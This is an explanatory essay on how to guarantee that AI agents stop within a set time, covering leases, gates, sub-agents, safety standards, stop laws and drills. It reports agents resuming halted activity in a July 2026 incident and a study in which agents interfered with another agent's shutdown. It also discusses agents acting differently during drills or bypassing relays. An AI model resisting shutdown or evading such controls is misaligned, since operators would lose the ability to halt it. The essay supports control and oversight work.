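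If message delays have no limit, the operator can't count on ever finding out whether a stop order has arrived. A confirmation would show that it had, but until one arrives, the order may still be on its way, or the machine may have obeyed it and the confirmation may be delayed. Waiting longer doesn't distinguish these cases, so nobody can promise that the operator will know within five seconds, or even within a day.

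Further confirmations don't help if two machines have to act together. Computer scientists have illustrated this since the 1970s with the problem of two generals who win only if they attack at the same time, and whose messengers may be captured. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message attacks whether or not it arrives, because he never finds out. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive. The exchange would then work without the last message, so it wasn't the shortest, which is a contradiction. Two refund workers have the same problem if one may cancel a payment only when the other cancels the matching order.

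When a machine goes silent, the others also cannot tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a consequence for machines that must agree on a yes-or-no decision. If the network eventually delivers every message but has no time limit for doing so, and one machine may crash, no method without random choices can guarantee that the others ever decide. The proof starts from a situation in which both answers are still possible, and shows that the network can always keep both possible by delaying the next message until after suitable others.

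Many stops don't require agreement, because each machine can safely halt without knowing what the others have decided. Agreement matters when machines must all complete or all undo a shared transaction, or when several copies of a controller must settle whether an order is in force.

Khan built the second kind of arrangement, with three copies of SoundGate that agree on every decision. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds. This was a single trial on one machine, and the 1985 theorem means that no such time can be guaranteed unless delays are limited. The gate releases nothing until a new leader takes over, so a long election delays legitimate refunds but doesn't let late ones through.

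A gate also reduces the number of places a stop order has to reach. If all 40 machines need the gate's approval before each refund, the order only needs to reach the gate. The gate will then refuse each machine's next request, even if that machine never received the order. The drawback is that every action requires a round trip over the network. When Khan simulated round trips of about 10 milliseconds between the three copies and to their users, the median response took 21.5 milliseconds.

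### Permissions that expire

In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed a different solution for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. The server gives each computer a lease, which lets it use its copy for a limited time. If a file has to be changed and the server can't reach a computer that holds a lease on it, the server waits until the lease runs out.

A stop can rely on permissions that expire. For example, a controller gives each refund worker permission to act for three seconds, which the worker must renew to continue. After a stop order, the controller grants no more renewals. It doesn't have to reach the workers, because their existing permissions expire on their own.

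The worker must count the three seconds from when it sends the renewal request. If it counted from when the reply arrived, a reply delayed for a minute by the network would give it three more seconds long after the stop order.

The bound then depends on the length of the lease L, the largest fraction ρ by which a worker's clock may run slow, and the longest time d from the worker's last check until the refund commits:

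$$T = \frac{L}{1-\rho} + d$$

Suppose a clock may run 1% slow and a refund commits at most 1.5 seconds after the check. A three-second lease can then last 3 / 0.99 = 3.03 seconds in real time, so the last refund commits within 4.53 seconds after the controller stops granting renewals. The vendor therefore keeps its five-second promise if the order reaches the controller within 0.47 seconds.

The weak part of this calculation is d. A worker might check its lease, pause for 20 seconds while its virtual machine moves to another computer, and then send the refund. The network could also delay the refund. If these delays have no limit, neither does d, and the lease doesn't limit when actions already sent take effect.

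The vendor can solve this by having a gateway at the payment service check the permission. The controller writes an expiry time into each permission, the worker attaches the permission to the refund, and the gateway rejects the refund after that time. The controller's and gateway's clocks must then show nearly the same time, which is a stronger requirement than running at nearly the same speed. If the gateway's clock is at most 0.1 seconds behind the controller's, and the gateway needs at most one second to capture a payment, the last refund commits within 3 + 0.1 + 1 = 4.1 seconds. Delays between the worker and the gateway no longer matter, because a refund that arrives after the expiry time fails.

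Shorter leases stop the agent sooner but make it more likely to stop by accident. If workers renew once a second, a three-second lease can outlast a network failure of about two seconds. A longer failure may stop refunds although nobody ordered a stop. A ten-second lease could outlast a failure of about nine seconds, but the vendor could no longer promise to stop the agent within five.

The stop order still has to reach the controller. A button wired directly to the controller can deliver it within a known time. If the operator is far away, the controller can also depend on a lease that the operator's console keeps renewing. Losing the connection then has the same effect as pressing the button, and the length of this second lease adds to the time bound.

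### Sub-agents and copies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a network of agents with different skills rather than as a single system. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. In the larger networks they expect, agents could also find each other without a coordinator, buy services in a market and give narrow tasks to people.

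A stop order for the first agent has to follow all these delegations. If each agent passes the order on to the agents it delegated to, the order can fall behind the task. Suppose each agent hands its task to a new agent after 0.5 seconds and then ends, while the order takes 0.6 seconds to follow each handover. If the order arrives after the first agent has handed over its task, it never catches up.

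Leases avoid having to track down each sub-agent to stop it, if every sub-agent inherits the expiry time of the agent that engaged it. All permissions derived from a three-second lease then end within the same three seconds, however many agents are involved. The vendor must not let agents grant fresh leases, because a chain of sub-agents could then outlast any deadline. The same could happen if each sub-agent had its own task budget.

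This covers only actions that require the vendor's permission. If the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to collect a parcel, the courier's agent works under the courier's rules, and the shop can only request a cancellation. The shop should therefore count the request to the courier as the commit point in its guarantee.

A copy of the agent on another machine raises a similar problem. It can't issue refunds through the shop's payment service without a valid permission, but it can still send messages from another account or start more copies. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, newly started agents similarly resumed the activity that staff had halted.

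Tomašev and colleagues warn that central oversight of large agent networks may not be possible. They propose that agents trade inside a market separated from the open internet and reach outside data only through approved gateways. A person would check outputs before they affect the real world. The gateways would be natural places to check leases. The benefit would depend on keeping agents inside the market, which becomes harder as more companies connect their own agents.

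### Agents that would each accept a stop

A gateway works whether or not the agents cooperate. If a stop depends on their cooperation, showing that each agent would comply when acting alone isn't enough.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an agent has the same goal as its owner but is uncertain whether a planned action would be good for the owner. The agent can act at once, or wait and let the owner switch it off. If the owner judges correctly and waiting has no drawback, the agent does at least as well by waiting. In an off-switch game with several agents, this reasoning can fail because the agents also react to each other.

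Suppose the purchasing agents of two shops both want the last pallet of a product. The pallet is equally likely to bring each shop a profit of 10 or a loss of 2, independently of the other shop, and only that shop's manager can tell which. An agent with no competitor waits for its manager's decision. Buying at once would gain 4 on average, while waiting gains 5 because the manager lets the purchase go ahead only when it is profitable.

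With both agents in the market, the average gain for one of them is as follows:

| This agent | Other agent waits | Other agent buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3.75 | 0 |
| Buys at once | 4 | 2 |

If both managers wait, each approves half the time. A manager who approves gets the pallet with probability ¾, because a coin toss decides who gets it when both approve. Each manager's average payoff is therefore 10 × ½ × ¾ = 3.75. If both buy immediately, each gets the pallet half the time, for an average payoff of 2.

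If two shops each use a buying agent, and each agent does better by buying at once whatever the other does, both agents will buy before their managers can stop them, even though each would have waited if it were alone. Both shops then do worse than if the agents had waited. A proof that each agent accepts its off-switch when alone therefore doesn't apply to the pair. The proof would have to cover the agents together, including those that belong to other companies.

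An external gate that holds both purchases until the managers decide would bring the average back to 3.75. If only one shop installs the gate, its agent waits while the other shop's agent buys at once, and the shop with the gate gets nothing. Shops in this position would want a rule that binds all of them, or a seller that accepts only approved orders.

### Which assumptions make a bound provable

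When a system runs on many machines, the assumptions depend on how the vendor delivers the stop. In the following table, D is the longest time an order can take to arrive, and h is the longest time a machine needs to obey it. As before, d is the longest time from an action's last check until the action commits, and ε is the largest difference between clocks.

| Method | Last effect after the order | Assumptions |
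|---|---|---|
| Send the order to every machine | D + h + d | Every order arrives within D, and the vendor knows of every machine |
| Refuse actions at one gate | D + d | The order reaches the gate within D, and every action passes through the gate |
| Let permissions expire, with a check at the service | D + L + ε + d | The order reaches the controller within D, the clocks agree to within ε, every action needs a permission, and sub-agents inherit its expiry |

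The first method requires a limit on delay for every machine, including those that are overloaded or disconnected when the stop order goes out. For the other two methods, D applies to only one connection, which the vendor can build for this purpose and keep free of other traffic.

Zhan and colleagues found that a measured delay does not set an upper limit when confirmations slowed down in their smart-home trials. With a dedicated line and an expiry time on every permission, a similar slowdown between the workers and the payment service would make legitimate refunds fail but would not delay the stop.

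## What laws and safety standards accept as a guarantee

Even a proof that a system will stop within a set time holds only while the equipment works, and cables break and clocks drift. Industrial safety engineers therefore rarely ask for a proof that covers every possible run. They treat a guarantee as a stated failure rate under stated assumptions. For example, they might accept an emergency stop that fails one time in 200, provided that someone tests its relay every year.

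### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0: the control system cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power, and the control system cuts the power once it is at rest.
- Category 2: the machine brakes under power, and the power stays on afterwards.

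An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the machine ends up without power. Which is safer depends on the machine. A large saw blade might keep spinning for a minute after a power cut, so it is better to brake it first. For the refund agent, killing all the workers at once resembles category 0, asking them to finish and then killing them resembles category 1, and pausing them resembles category 2.

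Engineers work out each machine's time limit from how close people can get to it, because no single limit would suit every machine. Under a related standard, ISO 13855, they assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If a light barrier triggers the stop and the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop moving, the barrier must be at least 0.8 metres from the moving parts, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.7 seconds, the 0.8 metres increases to 1.12. The stopping time usually comes from measurements that the operator has to repeat as the machine ages.

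### When the clock starts

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. It runs from the moment a fault occurs to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervened. Within that interval, the car has to detect the fault and then either reach a safe state or switch to an emergency mode that is safe for a limited time.

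This interval starts when the fault occurs, while a bounded-time stop guarantee counts only from the stop order. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent send two wrong refunds of 50 euros each second, and the shop can absorb a loss of 10,000 euros. The interval is then 100 seconds. If staff need 20 seconds to notice the fault and 60 to decide, and the agent stops within 5 seconds of the order, the total is 85 seconds, which is within the limit. If noticing takes 45 seconds instead, the stop order comes after 105 seconds, which is too late even if the agent stops instantly.

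In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI could have ordered its agents to stop because of the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A guarantee that OpenAI's agents stop within five seconds of an order would not have covered the nine days from 11 to 20 July.

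### One worked rate

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. One such function is cutting the power when someone presses a button. The standard has four grades, called safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or all the time.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
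|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a relay cuts the refund agent's connection to the payment service, and the shop needs it less than once a year. Relays of this type stick in the closed position once in a million hours of use on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If the shop tests the relay every 8,760 hours (once a year), a relay that sticks does so on average halfway between two tests. The average probability that it fails when needed is therefore about

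$$\frac{\lambda\,\tau}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

where λ is the failure rate per hour and τ is the time between tests. That is one failure in about 228 stop orders, which falls within level 2. With monthly tests, it would be one in about 2,700, within the range for level 3. The number alone doesn't earn the level, because the standard also has requirements for the design and for how engineers develop and check it.

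The benefit of a second relay in the same line is limited because a power surge or a maintenance mistake can disable both at once. If the two failed independently, both would be stuck about once in 39,000 orders. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, both would be stuck about once in 2,200 orders, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

### Whether a learned system can have a failure rate

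The relay's failure rate is credible because manufacturers can observe many identical relays, which wear out in much the same way everywhere. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in the code causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes software development methods for each level instead of calculating a failure rate from the software's parts. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

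To measure the rate directly, testers would have to run a system for about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. Only then could they say with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one in 10 million hours, the limit for level 3. That would take a single copy more than 3,400 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this objection in 1993 to using tests to show very low failure rates for software in general.

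Running many copies of an agent helps only while they stay the same. A vendor with 1,000 copies collects about 730,000 hours of operation a month. If the vendor replaces the language model every month, each version's hours can support a claim of at most about four failures per million hours, which is level 1. To count hours from earlier versions, the vendor would need a reason to think the new version fails no more often, but Khan found that changing the model can alter how often an agent requests several actions at once.

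An AI agent's behaviour can also change because someone is about to use the shutdown mechanism, whereas a relay doesn't become more likely to stick for that reason. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study from September 2026 in which Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested whether agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Across 17 models, they did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents and in 8.4% of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show how often agents would resist a shutdown in real use. Because the rate differed more than fourfold between the two test conditions, the results also give little basis for predicting the rate under other conditions.

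For stop mechanisms, then, a failure rate seems defensible for the relay but not for the agent. Engineers usually keep the learned system out of the safety function, so that the rate covers only the relay, the cable and the button. This works if the agent cannot affect any of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the law has traditionally assumed that people may resist a stop but machines do not. The standard failure-rate calculation also relies on the assumption that machines do not resist, which counting past relay failures cannot test.

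### Stop buttons in the law

Perez, a law professor, surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those cover a system already running. Those three are from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or something similar to bring them "to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so an agent that only handles refunds would probably fall outside the rule. The article gives no deadline for the halt, and Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. The provider has to assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation, but the article doesn't specify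 a test of the button. The duties for high-risk systems are law but don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Whether an agent has reached a safe state also depends on where someone stopped it. Perez lists six places where someone can stop an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. If the model provider stops answering requests, the agent's program on the shop's server may still complete refunds the model has already ordered. No instrument in the survey covers a halt at several of these places at once.

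Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

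The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that there had been a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The bill sets no numerical deadline for the shutdown. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. The bill does not define a safe state. In writing the rules, however, the Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated set of measures that includes moving dependent services to a backup. The bill provides for an audit after the company confirms the shutdown, but not for a test beforehand. It also excludes incidents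 that occur in structured testing. OpenAI's agents were undergoing an evaluation in July 2026, so a company in that position could argue that the exclusion applied, even though the attack reached another company's systems. According to Perez, the bill was with a House subcommittee in early October.

Other US proposals were no further along. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt on 16 September to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and that Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for controlling AI agents. Such a standard could eventually supply the deadlines and tests that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

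California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September. According to Financial Express, it calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models and on continuing independent checks that these mechanisms work. The checks would go further than the federal bill's audit because they wouldn't require an incident first. But the order only begins an advisory process, for which four experts were named on 23 September, and does not itself set a time limit for developers.

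### Guidance without legal force

Official guidance describes the technical problem in more detail than the laws do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice in August 2026. According to Gulf News's summary, stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its link to the servers that run the model. These controls cover at least two more of the places on Perez's list. Organisations can adapt the advice to their own systems, but it is not a standard that a vendor could fail to meet.

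The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists interruptibility as the eighth of its ten principles for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence and practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and that multi-agent systems are still a subject of research. Scientists and companies wrote the report, and compliance is voluntary.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend testing control measures before use and having a shutdown policy in case monitoring fails. Before restarting agents, an organisation should check that the shutdown mechanism and other barriers work, and senior leadership has to be satisfied with the risk. This is one of the few provisions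 that deal with how a system stays stopped and who may restart it.

Lawmakers set firm deadlines when it is clear what has to end. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. California gives AI providers 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the required labelling of AI-generated content. Both limits are far too long for stopping an agent that makes 40 tool calls a second.

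A government has also used export controls, which were not written for the purpose, to stop AI models at much shorter notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it restored full access on 1 July. The order ended access to a service, which is much easier to verify than whether every agent using that service had reached a safe state.

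### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also examined what happened when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Of 1,400 incidents, 187 dropped out because the AI was incidental to the harm. Something stopped the system in 241 of the remaining 1,213, or about 20%:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a company or other private institution | 76 |
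| Order by an agency or the executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in technical stops, the subject of most of the computer science on this question, were the least common kind. Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, had a missing element been in place. That element was the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology in 506 incidents and the technology itself in 126. In the other 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not.

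The balance reverses for the systems most relevant here. Among agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. Among physical harms, technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. Giving a regulator the power to order a stop would therefore have little effect on many of these systems unless someone also built the means to stop them.

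Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently. Perez wrote the categories beforehand, settled disagreements by fixed rules, and decided the harder cases personally. The models agreed in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because there is no measure of agreement for it. It also depends on a rule that counts harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable filter would count many of those cases as missing technology instead.

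The 20% figure may understate how often attempts to stop an AI system succeed, because a system that someone stops before it does harm is less likely to appear in the database. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and operators stop 800 of them in time. If one in 16 of the stopped cases becomes public, along with all 200 of the others, the database contains 250 incidents with a stop rate of 20%, although the true rate was 80%. The database includes some near misses, and Perez considers the underreporting only a partial limitation, but nobody knows how many others are missing.

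The figures also give little indication of how quickly systems were stopped. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of the first offensive posts counts as a stop, as would an automatic cut-off within a second.

### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, held before any emergency, an organisation tells its AI agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should get no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed this drill, and that agents that will work as a team must be tested as a team.

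Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how such a drill might run. Adapted to the refund agent, it would have these steps:

1. An employee gives the agent several harmless tasks in a test account, including a refund that is waiting in a queue and an email that is about to go out.
2. Halfway through, an authorised person withdraws the agent's permission.
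3. Someone checks, without relying on the agent's own screen, whether the queued actions stopped, the passwords and keys became invalid, the sub-agents ended and the logs recorded it all.

To test the vendor's promise, the shop would also need to check the payment service's log for the time of the last refund. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that people must be able to stop a system "within the time the mission requires". It also reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. That may have been fast enough there, but the refund agent could make 144,000 tool calls in an hour.

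A single drill is most useful when it fails, because it can reveal a tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate, which a proof about the gate would not. A successful drill shows only that the stop worked once, with that day's tools and workload. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 100 fails, the shop would need about 300 consecutive successful drills, which would take 25 years at one a month. Automated drills could produce 300 results in a day, but they would have to send the stop order at many different moments, and the count would start again after any change that could affect the stop.

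The agent may also behave differently in a drill. This is a serious problem if the stop depends on the agent's cooperation, but a much smaller one if the drill tests a relay or gate that the agent can't influence. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

For the refund agent, the three kinds of evidence compare as follows:

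| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A successful drill | The stop worked on this occasion, in the time measured | Stop orders at other moments, and changes since the drill |
| A failure rate | The relay fails in about one of 228 stop orders, given yearly tests | Causes of failure that the rate does not include, such as an agent that finds a way around the relay |
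| A proof | The gate releases no refund after it has received the order, in any run that the model allows | Broken hardware, tools that bypass the gate, and other differences between the model and the real system |

To check the vendor's five-second claim, a regulator could ask for the proof and the failure rate on paper, but it would have to watch the drill or send someone independent to run it. Continuing checks of the kind sought in California's order could include such drills. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government's first check could be the audit after a real emergency.
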